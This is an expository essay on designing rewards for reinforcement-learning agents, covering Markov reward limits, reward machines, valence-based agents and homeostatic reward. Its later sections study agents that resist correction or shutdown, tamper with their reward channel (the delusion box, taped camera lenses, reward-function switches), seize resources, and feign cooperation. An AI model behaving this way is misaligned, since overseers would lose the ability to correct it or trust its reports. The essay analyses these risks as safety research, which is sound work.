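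A designer can also use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterize any set of deterministic policies. For the two-state task with γ = 0.9, two rewards are enough. One gives 1 for each a, the other gives 1 for each b, and a policy is acceptable if its return is at least 4.7 on both. The policies ab and ba meet this condition, while aa and bb each have a return of 0 on one of the rewards.

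### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies, including random ones, in the designer's order. This is stricter than making one deterministic, memoryless policy optimal, which a designer who knows the policy can easily do by rewarding its actions with 1 and all others with 0. But training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones correctly.

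Suppose a household robot can either clean or water the plants at each step, and earns 1 point toward whichever task it does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always cleaning earns 10 points for cleaning and none for watering, and always watering does the reverse. Choosing between them with equal probability at each step earns an average of 5 points for each. A designer who judges the robot by the lower of its two average scores prefers the random policy and ranks the other two equally. A weighted sum of the scores can rank those two equally only if it gives both tasks the same weight, but then all three policies tie.

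Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can replace several objectives only if it ranks policies the same way as some fixed weighted sum of those objectives. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes judging policies by their worst score, putting one objective strictly before another, and maximizing one objective while keeping another above a threshold. Memory doesn't help the designer of the household robot either, because the designer's ranking violates the independence axiom. Always cleaning and always watering rank equally, but a coin flip between them ranks higher. Memory would help if the designer wanted the two scores to be balanced within every run, because the robot could then keep track of both scores.

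Combining objectives with different time preferences also requires a non-Markovian reward, according to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). Suppose an agent serves two people equally, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. A payment now has a combined weight of 2, and a payment one step later has a combined weight of 1.4, so the agent should take a payment of 1 now rather than 1.25 at the next step. Between steps 10 and 11, the combined weight falls by only about 10%, so the agent should wait for the 1.25. The agent therefore has to know how much time has passed. This breaks the fifth axiom, under which ten steps of waiting shouldn't reverse a preference.

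Aversion to risk is also hard to express as a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate compare a certain return of 5 with an equal chance of 11 or 0. An ordinary agent takes the gamble, because the gamble's expected return is 5.5. Economists model caution by applying a concave function to the total. If that function is a square root, the certain return is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express this caution, because if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable history in the same order, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. Some environments allow exceptions because they make most histories impossible, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the reward might fail elsewhere. An agent that remembers its return so far and the time elapsed can be cautious in this way, since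 the designer can reward each increase in the square root of the return.

Memory solves some problems of risk but not all. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. The designer wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom, and remembering the first reward solves this example. But ranking all prospects by average and variance also violates independence. If the penalty is three times the variance, a certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1, but a 50% chance of 2 and otherwise 0 (1 − 3 × 1 = −2) is worse than a 50% chance of 1 and otherwise 0 (0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25).

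Skalse and Abate's last class of goals, which they call modal, is about what the agent could do rather than what it does. Their example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. In a known environment, the designer can work out from which states the agent can return and penalize all the others. But those penalties may be wrong in another environment, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward expresses a modal goal in every environment, unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. This matters if the designer trains a robot in a simulator and then uses it in the real world, where a door may lock behind it.

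### Adding memory to the state

The standard repair for goals like "visit A, then B" is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, do this with a finite state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states and rules for moving between them. As the agent acts, the machine watches for certain events and determines which reward applies. For the robot, it needs three states:

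| Machine state | Meaning | What changes it | Reward for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | The robot hasn't visited A | Entering A leads to u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | The robot has visited A but not B since | Entering B leads to u₂ | 1 |
| u₂ | The task is complete | Nothing | None |

Suppose there is a hall between A and B, and the robot starts in the hall. Without memory, a deterministic policy always leaves the hall in the same direction, so the robot can't visit both rooms. If the state includes both the room and the machine state, "hall, u₀" and "hall, u₁" are different states, and the best policy goes to A from the first and to B from the second. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.81 from "hall, u₀", because the reward comes on the third move, and 1 from "hall, u₁". The reward for going from the hall to B was sometimes 0 and sometimes 1 when the state was only the room. It now depends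 only on the current state and action, so it is Markov again.

Toro Icarte and Klassen also show the machine to the agent, which can then learn more from each move. If the robot goes from the hall to B before visiting A, it can work out that the same move would have earned a reward if it had visited A first. In their experiments, agents that used the machine's structure needed less experience and learned better policies.

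A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can handle sequences, loops and conditions but can't count without limit. For example, it can't express the goal of visiting B exactly as often as A over an unlimited run. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal, including reward machines, and finds a different limit. Suppose the designer wants the robot to reach B eventually and doesn't care when. A robot that heads for B with a 1% chance at each step will arrive with probability 1, and so will one with a 0.01% chance, but one with no chance never will. The value of the policy should jump from 1 to 0 when the chance reaches zero. A discounted reward can't produce this jump, with or without a reward machine, because its return changes continuously with the policy.

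Linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "eventually B" or "never C", can express this goal. But a statement is either true or false of a history, so it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism they studied is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimize. They consider only policies without memory and leave the difficulty of optimization to later work.

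### What the repair concedes

The machine state describes what the agent has done, while an environment state describes the world outside the agent. Two robots in identical halls of identical buildings can be in different machine states because only one has visited A.

The designer also has to choose the extra memory to fit the goal. If the goal changes to "visit B, then A", the robot needs to remember different visits, even though nothing about the building or how the robot moves has changed. Part of what the designer wants is then in the state, whereas in an ordinary POMDP all of it is in the reward.

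Sometimes the current state of the world already contains the information about the past that the reward needs. If the robot picks up a key in A and has to take it to B, a complete description of the world includes where the key is, so a Markov reward for arriving with the key needs no extra memory. The designer has to add memory only if the reward depends on something in the past that can't be determined from the current state.

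A Markov reward can express even the two-state task if the state includes enough memory. If every action moves the agent to the other state, the designer can store the agent's previous action in the state and give a reward of 1 for every action that differs from it. At the extreme, if every history is its own state, any reward on histories is Markov. So the claim that a goal has a Markov reward means little unless someone has fixed the states beforehand, as Abel and colleagues do.

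The agent also needs access to the machine state. If the designer doesn't supply it, the robot has to track its visits itself. If the robot can't recognise A, the problem is partially observable again.

### States derived from goals

If the right state depends on the goal, a designer could start from the goal and derive the states. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that people and animals represent the world this way. They object that standard models describe the world first and evaluate it afterwards. Someone crossing a road needs to know about the traffic lights, while someone hailing a taxi there needs to know which cars are free. They draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things by the purposes they serve. On this view, very different objects count as cups because someone can drink from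 them.

Like Bowling and colleagues' work, the telic-state account defines a goal as a set of preferences over probability distributions of histories, which are called experiences. A telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a class of distributions that are equally good under the goal. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes that get there belong to one telic state. If the same person also wants coffee on the way, that state splits into routes that pass a favourite café and routes that don't.

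This removes the need to decide in advance that the robot's state should record visits to A. If only success matters, two policies belong to the same telic state exactly when they have the same probability of visiting A and then B.

However, a telic state can't replace an environment state, because it groups whole distributions by how good they are and doesn't help the agent predict what happens next. The agent still needs a model of its environment to find out which distribution a policy will produce. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model and don't address how it was learned. The walker who decides to get coffee can sort the routes again only if that model includes which streets pass the café.

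## Attaching value to interactions instead of states

A designer can also attach value to what the agent does and receives rather than to states. Georgeon, Marshall and Gay (2012), in *Interactional Motivation in Artificial Systems*, call this interactional motivation. An agent motivated this way selects a behaviour for the sake of enacting it rather than for the value of its outcome. "Outcome" has to mean the state the behaviour leads to, because an interaction already includes its result. For example, biting food and tasting that it is good is a single interaction, so an agent that likes this interaction does care how the bite turns out.

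Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, such as working for a salary, from intrinsic motivation, such as listening to music for pleasure. Georgeon, Marshall and Gay place their idea alongside intrinsic motivation because it doesn't refer to the environment's state. Unlike with curiosity and similar drives, the designer explicitly sets the agent's inborn likes and dislikes, as valences.

### Two agents that look for food

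The IDEAL Course's *Interactional motivation in agents and robots* compares two ways to make an agent seek food. In the first, the designer assigns a positive reward to the states of the world in which the agent reaches food. With a real robot, the experimenter or an automatic device presses a "reward button" when the robot reaches the food. In the second, the designer defines the interaction of biting and tasting good food and gives it a positive valence. The second designer never specifies which things are food, so the agent can discover new foods.

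Suppose the world contains apples, and someone later adds pears. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching an apple gets nothing for a pear until the designer edits the reward. An agent rewarded for good taste can bite a pear, find that it tastes good, and seek out pears from then on.

But something still has to determine which bites taste good. In a simulator, the function that computes results does this, and its programmer may have to add pears to it. In a robot, a sensor does it, and a sugar detector would respond to pears even if nobody had thought of them. A state-based reward could use the same criterion by giving 1 whenever there is sugar in the agent's mouth. The second agent is more flexible because its designer defined food by a property instead of a list, and a designer who rewards states can do the same.

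### A minimal agent

The course's next lesson, *Implementation*, hosted by the French laboratory LIRIS, contains about the simplest program that could count as interactionally motivated. The agent has two experiments, and each always produces its own result. The first interaction has a valence of −1 and the second +1. A variable called "mood" becomes "pained" after a negative valence and "pleased" otherwise. The agent switches experiments if the mood is "pained" and repeats the last one if not.

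| Step | Mood before | Experiment | Valence of the interaction | Mood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not set | first | −1 | pained |
| 2 | pained | second | +1 | pleased |
| 3 | pleased | second | +1 | pleased |

The agent repeats the second experiment forever. It has no goal state, and the environment has no state, but a reader can predict this behavior from the two valences.

The agent doesn't maximize anything. According to the lesson, if more interactions were available, it would stick to the first one it tried that had a positive valence. If a third experiment had a valence of +5, an agent that had already found the +1 would never try it. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted total from then on would be 10 instead of 50. The lesson's assignment is to add boredom, so that the agent sometimes tries something else even though it knows the result may be painful. The lesson leaves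 open whether boredom should come from repeating an interaction or from always being pleased, and says that different programmers should be expected to produce agents that behave differently.

### Sharks and a predator

The simulated sharks in *Artificial Interactionism* , which swim by flapping forward, left or right, have more to learn. A sideways flap turns a shark by about 45 degrees, and its speed builds up over several flaps and decays through friction. It sees twelve coloured pixels that cover the half-circle in front of it. Guillermin and Georgeon attach valences to the results of these movements, and report only their signs:

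| Result | When the shark receives it | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| closer | a patch of colour grows in its field of view | positive |
| eat | it enters a violet tile, which then disappears | positive |
| social | it touches another shark with its nose | positive |
| bump | it runs into a solid block | negative |
| tactile | it feels which of the neighbouring positions hold solid blocks | zero |

A default result also has a valence of zero. Because "closer" has a positive valence, a shark swims towards whatever stands out, and so explores. When it arrives, it receives other results and associates those that overlap in its spatial memory, which teaches it which colours go with food, other sharks and solid blocks. It then tends to approach food and other sharks and to avoid blocks. In one scene, a shark's memory still holds the position of a violet tile that has passed out of view behind it.

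Guillermin and Georgeon describe this behaviour without scoring it. The IDEAL Course explains that the designers of these agents don't measure how well they reach a predefined goal, because nobody programmed them to seek one. Guillermin and Georgeon suggest asking human observers whether an agent seems curious or playful, or appears to pursue its own interests, as a sort of Turing test for robots.

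Such descriptions are hard to evaluate. The "closer" valence draws a shark towards any coloured object, so a shark that swims to food may not have learned that the object is food. Avoiding blocks is better evidence of learning, because the "closer" valence draws the shark towards them too. One could also measure learning without a predefined goal by counting the tiles a shark eats in a thousand flaps and comparing it with a shark that flaps at random, or one that can't store associations.

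A more recent predator by Gay and colleagues has numerical valences: 50 for eating, 2 for moving forward, −3 for turning and −5 for colliding. It chooses the interaction with the highest utility:

utility(i) = valence(i) + β Σ valence(a) · f(d)

The sum runs over the objects in the predator's memory that interaction i would bring closer. For each object, a is the interaction that the object makes possible, and d is the number of interactions the predator needs to reach it. The function f decreases with distance, and β sets the weight of delayed satisfaction.

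Suppose β is 0.5, f(d) is 1/d, and a fish is four interactions away, starting with a left turn. Turning left has a utility of −3 + 0.5 × 50 / 4 = 3.25 and moving forward has a utility of 2, so the predator turns towards the fish. Gay and colleagues note that the valence of eating can fall when the agent is satisfied. If it fell from 50 to 10, turning left would have a utility of −1.75, and the predator would move forward instead.

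### Luring instead of programming

The IDEAL Course concedes that agents designed with valences can hardly be programmed to perform a task, so anyone who wants them to perform one has to train them. In the shark simulation, the user can at most lure a shark to a place by putting food there. Guillermin and Georgeon think that specifying outside goals indirectly may be possible but would be extremely difficult, and perhaps useless. They suggest that these agents might not win adversarial games but could become interesting companions.

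A designer who wants a box in a particular room could use a robot that likes eating. The robot could learn to push the box there if a machine in the room dispensed food whenever the box arrived. But the machine has to detect the box, which a state-based reward also required. The robot's chance of eating now depends on where the box is, so the designer has moved the condition on the state from the reward function to the machine. The robot will also ignore the box if it finds an easier meal elsewhere, whereas a reward for the box's location alone would give it no reason to look for meals.

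The course's statement that the agent has "no predefined goal to reach" is true only in the sense that no part of the agent's program tests whether the world is in a goal state. Guillermin and Georgeon say that by setting the valences, the designer indirectly defines which goals the agent will tend to reach.

Gay and colleagues' predator predicts where a fish will go from the valences it attributes to the fish, which in the demonstration were 2 for sliding over seaweed and −0.2 for bumping into a wall. It then heads for a point on the fish's route to the seaweed and eats the fish on the way. Without the prediction, it chases the fish, which swims just as fast, and can't catch it until the fish stops. The demonstration is simple, and the researchers supplied the fish's valences instead of having the predator estimate them, as it had in earlier work. Still, if the valences and the surroundings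 are enough to predict where an agent is heading, then for an observer's purposes the valences have given the agent a goal.

### Is a valence more than a reward?

Any set of valences has an equivalent Markov reward, so a reward on action-result pairs can favour anything that valences can. The agent may use the two differently, though. Gay and colleagues' predator knows its valences from the start, so it loses interest in the fish as soon as the valence of eating falls. An agent that had learned only the long-run value of each action, as in Q-learning, would have to relearn those values.

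This is an advantage, but a POMDP planner that knows R has it too. A valence is then a reward that the agent knows in advance and that depends only on the action and its result.

Calling this self-motivation is harder to defend. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that machines can have something like intrinsic motivation, but he finds a formal distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation elusive. Georgeon, Marshall and Gay offer a formal criterion, that the motivation must not refer to the environment's state. This criterion is too broad because it classifies goals by the information they depend on, which does little to show whose goals they are. For example, "press the button and see the score go up" is an interaction, so an agent that valued it would count as self-motivated, even though it would play a video game for points like any other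 game-playing program.

### Goals as reference values

A fixed positive valence is as large after the hundredth meal as after the first, so the agent never reaches a point where it stops seeking food. William Powers, whom Guillermin and Georgeon cite as a predecessor, defined goals in a way that includes a stopping point. In his perceptual control theory, a goal is a reference value for a perception, and the organism acts to keep the perception close to that value. The commentary *Control of perception should be operationalized as a fundamental property* states the theory's central claim, that the feedback loop uses behaviour to control perception and doesn't control behaviour itself.

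Powers (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describes a single loop with two independent variables, the reference signal and the disturbance. Take a heated room where the temperature the system perceives is the sum of what the heating and the weather contribute, and where the heating is proportional to the error:

heating = gain × (reference − temperature)

Substituting this into the sum gives

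temperature = (gain × reference + weather) / (1 + gain)

Suppose the reference is 20 degrees and the gain is 99. If the weather contributes 5 degrees, the temperature is 19.85. If the weather's contribution falls to −5, the temperature drops only to 19.75, because the heating's contribution rises from 14.85 to 24.75. An observer who recorded only the heating would see large changes in behaviour, while the perceived temperature hardly moves. Changing the reference would also change the heating, even if the weather stayed the same. Powers's full model has many such loops running in parallel and arranged in layers.

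Perceptual control theory is clearly related to the experience-based tradition. In *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality*, Richards and von Glasersfeld (1979) connected Powers's model to a constructivist theory of knowledge. But Guillermin and Georgeon avoid calling the agent's input "feedback" because the word suggests holding a variable at a setpoint, which is not their aim. The theory remains disputed in psychology. A reviewer in The Psychologist asked whether it could bring a scientific revolution or was a radical but hollow idea with a cult-like following.

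Valences can express a reference value if the results of interactions are detailed enough. For example, the designer could give each interaction that ends with a temperature reading a valence equal to minus the reading's distance from 20. Powers adds a mechanism that works without learning or planning, provided that the heating pushes the temperature in the right direction. But the mechanism responds only to a present error, and an animal that waits until it is starving to look for food may not find any in time.

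### Rewards from the state of the body

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, ask how the reward function is designed for a biological system, which has no programmer to write one. One family of answers starts from homeostasis, the process that keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine it with reinforcement learning. They define a "drive" D that measures how far the body's levels are from their setpoints:

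D = (Σ |setpoint − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over the bodily variables, and n and m determine how quickly drive grows with distance. The reward for an event is how much it reduces drive.

Let n be 4 and m be 2, and suppose that a portion of food raises blood sugar by 2 units. With only one variable, drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. If the animal is 6 units short, eating reduces drive from 36 to 16, for a reward of 20. If it is 2 units short, the reward is 4. If it is at the setpoint, eating raises drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. If the animal is 6 units short of both sugar and water, the same food has a reward of only about 11.5. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hungrier rats work harder for food, and in which one need suppresses the appetite for things that satisfy another.

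They also prove that maximizing the discounted sum of these rewards is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of the drives. In discrete steps, one can see this by collecting the terms for each drive:

Σₜ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can get more reward only by lowering its drive early and keeping it low. Without discounting, the total reward over a run is the first drive minus the last, so an animal that nearly starved and then recovered would get as much reward as one that had eaten regularly.

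Because the reward covers later deviations, an agent can learn to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a cue and then an ethanol injection every day. At first their body temperature dropped, but over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, which shows that they had been compensating in advance.

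In a POMDP, the body lies outside the part of the system that makes decisions, so its levels belong to the environment state and the homeostatic reward is state-based. By the equation above, a valence of −D on every result favours the same policies as a reward for every reduction in drive. If each result includes the body's levels, fixed valences can therefore express the whole homeostatic goal without a reward on environment states. If the agent can't sense those levels, the designer has the same problem as with the lamp in the sealed room.

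### When something tastes good and is harmful

Suppose a berry tastes sweet but makes the agent ill an hour later. If "bite and taste something sweet" has a valence of 50 and the agent has no interaction that registers illness, it will keep eating the berries no matter how well it learns to predict the results of its actions. If feeling ill is an interaction with a valence of −200, an agent that connects the illness to the berries and takes later valences into account can learn to avoid them. The minimal agent can't learn this because it reacts only to its latest interaction.

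Keramati and Gutkin treat taste as an estimate of what food will do for the body. The animal computes its reward immediately from this estimate, while its body changes according to the food's actual effect. Behaviour is guaranteed to serve the body only if the estimate is right on average. Saccharin has no calories but tastes as if it did, so on this theory animals overestimate how much it will reduce their drive.

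An older experiment they discuss shows that water an animal doesn't taste can satisfy its thirst without teaching it a new response. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of the other. Only the first group took up the yellow key. Yet in a related test, the animals stopped responding after the same amount of water by either route. Keramati and Gutkin's simulation reproduces the difference between the groups because they set the estimate for water that bypasses the mouth to zero, so it illustrates their explanation without testing it independently.

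This result suits the interactionists, since the animals worked for the interaction of drinking and not for the bodily state it produced. More recent work on food points the other way. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (Weber, Yee and colleagues, 2025) argues that the signal that sustains reinforcement for food arises during digestion, below awareness, and not from immediate pleasure in the taste. ("Interoceptive" refers to sensing the inside of the body.) According to *In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025), animals update the value of a flavour according to how the food affected them. Illness after a meal creates an aversion to its taste, and nutrients create a preference. Sung and Small argue that an unhealthy diet weakens the internal signals this updating depends on.

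The two accounts are compatible if the animal learned or inherited the value of a taste because of the effects on the body that usually follow it. A thirsty animal may then work only for water it can taste, even though the value of the taste ultimately comes from what water does for the body. This would count against giving a sweet taste a large fixed valence. A designer who copied the biology would attach the fixed values to signals from digestion and let the agent learn the value of each taste.

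That is harder to build because the signals arrive long after the bite and at different speeds. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* describes stretch sensors in the gut, which detect food that will soon become available, and the hormone leptin, which tracks the body's energy over a longer period. In Guillermin and Georgeon's model, a stomach ache, like an unsolicited email, would count as the result of whatever the agent was doing at the time, and the agent would have to work out for itself that the berry caused it.

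The agent would also have to survive its first poisonous berry to learn from it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its setpoint with no knowledge of the dangers. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint, because each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment that made another such step less likely. But each action changed its internal state by only one unit. A berry that kills in one bite brings no small punishment first, so the agent needs an inborn dislike of it, such as a negative valence on its taste, set by a designer who knew about the berry.

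## Goals about the world and goals about the agent's own inputs

An agent with a fixed liking for the taste of sugar can satisfy it by eating fruit or, if it is capable enough, by running a wire to its own sugar detector, because both produce the same taste. A reward for actually having sugar in its mouth would distinguish the two, but the agent would then need a way to evaluate a state it can't observe directly. The difference hardly matters for a weak agent, which will never work out how to wire its detector.

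*Agents over Cartesian World Models* starts from a POMDP without its reward and adds the agent's internal states. A designer could then define a utility on actions, observations, environment states or internal states. The problem with the wire comes from defining the utility on observations.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this problem with agents modelled on AIXI. They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which the inner environment's output passes through before it reaches the agent. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The program can leave the observation unchanged or replace it with any observation the agent chooses. Ring and Orseau then ask which of four agents would use the box.

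| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching the goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Inputs that rule out hypotheses about the environment | Doesn't use it consistently |

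The agents don't know at first that the box exists, and they don't need to be certain of it to use it. Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to having a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using one. Ring and Orseau show that the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. This threshold is about 67% if the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, and about 91% if it expects 0.9.

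The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence because its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. Suppose three observations are enough to count as success, but producing them by acting in the world takes ten steps. Success in the world then has utility 2⁻¹⁰ and success through the box has utility 2⁻³, so the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that one exists is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

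The knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends only on its history, but it shows that a goal about inputs doesn't always lead to delusion. This agent gains utility by receiving inputs that some of its hypotheses failed to predict. Observations it wrote itself can't tell it anything about the inner environment, so it needs the outside world as a source of surprises. Ring and Orseau argue for this informally, and only for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it chooses its actions. They conclude that it behaves as designed, by which they mean only that it explores. A designer who wants a box moved to another room has no use for an agent that cares only about learning.

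A deluded agent may still have reasons to act in the world. Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the environment can replace the code only with a "simpleton" program that always sets the reward to 0. The reinforcement-learning agent can get a reward of 1 forever as long as its code survives, so it has the same best policy as an agent that only aims to survive. The reinforcement-learning agent can also replace the reward while leaving the rest of each observation intact, so it can still see threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the information they would need to stay safe, and might first look for somewhere to hide.

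### Why the rewards don't reveal what they are for

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that rewarding an agent for good outcomes can't teach it to value those outcomes. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in an article for The Decoder, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent's data fit two hypotheses about where its rewards come from equally well.

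The agent can test whether its rewards follow the box or the camera by writing "1" on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6. It should receive 0.6 if rewards follow the box and 1 if they follow the camera. It receives 1, because the designer connected the reward to the camera.

The experiment also loses the agent little reward. Suppose it loses 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99, and honest work would keep the box at 0.6. If rewards depend on the camera, the paper adds 0.4 at every later step, for a discounted total of 39.6. The experiment is therefore worthwhile even if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 0.3%.

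In the sealed room, the rewards were unlearnable because no experiment could tell the hypotheses apart. Here an experiment can tell them apart, but it supports the hypothesis the designer didn't want, because the agent's reward is not in fact the state of the world.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne take the argument much further. An agent that wants the camera to see a 1 forever can always use more energy to protect it from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, and would eventually compete with people for all the energy on Earth. Their conclusion rests on six assumptions, and each gives designers something to try to break:

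| Assumption about an advanced agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | Agents that do well without modelling where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Agents trained to stay close to human behaviour, or that are very pessimistic about the unfamiliar |
| It isn't strongly biased against the hypothesis that reward follows the signal | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
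| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Agents that care only about the next few steps |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that theory doesn't rule out | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| It can beat weaker agents in a contest if winning is possible | Agents that aren't advanced enough |

In the chessboard case, "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis for the agent than one that includes a computer, a memory cell and the planet they are on. The bias should be weaker in an agent that works in the physical world and already has a detailed model of it.

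Alex Turner makes a more basic objection in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but this doesn't imply that the trained agent wants reward. People can understand that a drug would feel intensely rewarding and still refuse it, because they don't want to become someone who pursues it. Quintin Pope adds that an agent that doesn't want reward might still seize control of its reward button to stop anyone from changing its values.

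Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue it, so it deliberately seeks reward, whatever its deeper motives. This reply works for agents that have to keep learning from reward while in use. It is weaker for an agent whose training has finished, since such an agent could have learned to pursue something that was merely correlated with reward.

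### Tampering with the reward function

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposes an agent that assigns utilities to the histories it predicts, instead of waiting for rewards to arrive. *Value Learning* summarises his argument that plain reinforcement learning maximises particular rewards, which can diverge from what people value. Dewey's agent can also be uncertain about which utility function is right.

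The utility function is now part of the agent's program, which a capable agent might be able to change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task. The two can differ because the agent changes the function that computes the reward or corrupts that function's input.

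Their example of the former is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. One setting determines the reward for each rock and another the reward for each diamond, and the agent can switch either setting between −1 and +1 by standing on a particular tile. The settings wrongly favour rocks at the start, but the user corrects them if the agent visits. Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each design would do.

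| Design | How it evaluates its plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the rewards it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything |
| Current reward, anticipating changes | By today's reward function, knowing that its later actions will follow whichever function is then in place | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | By today's reward function, as if it would also govern all later actions | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
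| Direct learning | By the intended reward function, which it infers from the user's corrections | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The two agents that use the current reward function have no reason to set both rewards to +1, because changing the function later wouldn't improve a plan's score today. They differ in whether they protect the function. If one expects the user to change its goal, it also expects to stop collecting rocks, which is a loss under the current function, so it has a reason to resist the change. The other ignores this effect and doesn't resist correction, but it might also fail to protect its reward function from accidents.

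A direct learner can plan for a correction before it comes, but it needs a rule for how the user's behaviour depends on the intended reward. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the rule from data. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It might also interrogate the user by force, since it has a reason to seek more information. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that doesn't require the designer to specify the rule. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, and optimises that function.

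Their results for agents that use the current reward function assume that the reward depends on states and not on the settings themselves, so a state-based reward is a safeguard here. They also assume that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption could fail if other people can read the settings, because an agent might then change its goal to convince them it will cooperate.

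Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal diagrams. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path runs from its action through that thing to its reward. The diagrams can therefore rule out a motive, but a path doesn't prove that the motive exists. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by changing it.

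### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

An agent with an incorruptible reward function can still feed it false information. In another version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

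Bill Hibbard answers this problem in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) by defining utility on the model of the world that the agent learns from its actions and observations. People do something similar when they watch a film. Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that what he sees on the screen updates his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

Everitt and colleagues treat this as a reward computed from the agent's belief state. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to there being a diamond in the goal area, and its camera is right 99% of the time. If it looks through a clean lens and sees a diamond, its new belief is

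0.99 × 0.1 / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.92

If it first tapes a picture of a diamond over that part of the lens, it will see one whether or not a diamond is there, so its new belief is

1 × 0.1 / (1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.1

A reward for the observation is 1 whether the agent achieves the desired state or tapes over the lens to produce the same observation. If the reward instead equals the agent's degree of belief that the state holds, taping the lens doesn't increase it, because the agent's history includes the taping and its model accounts for the tape's effect on what it observes.

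A planner for an ordinary POMDP already works this way, because it averages R over its belief state. The planner for the tiger problem couldn't gain by making itself hear a sound from the left, as long as its model included the trick. The delusion box is a problem for agents whose reward arrives through the same channel as their observations, as in most reinforcement learning.

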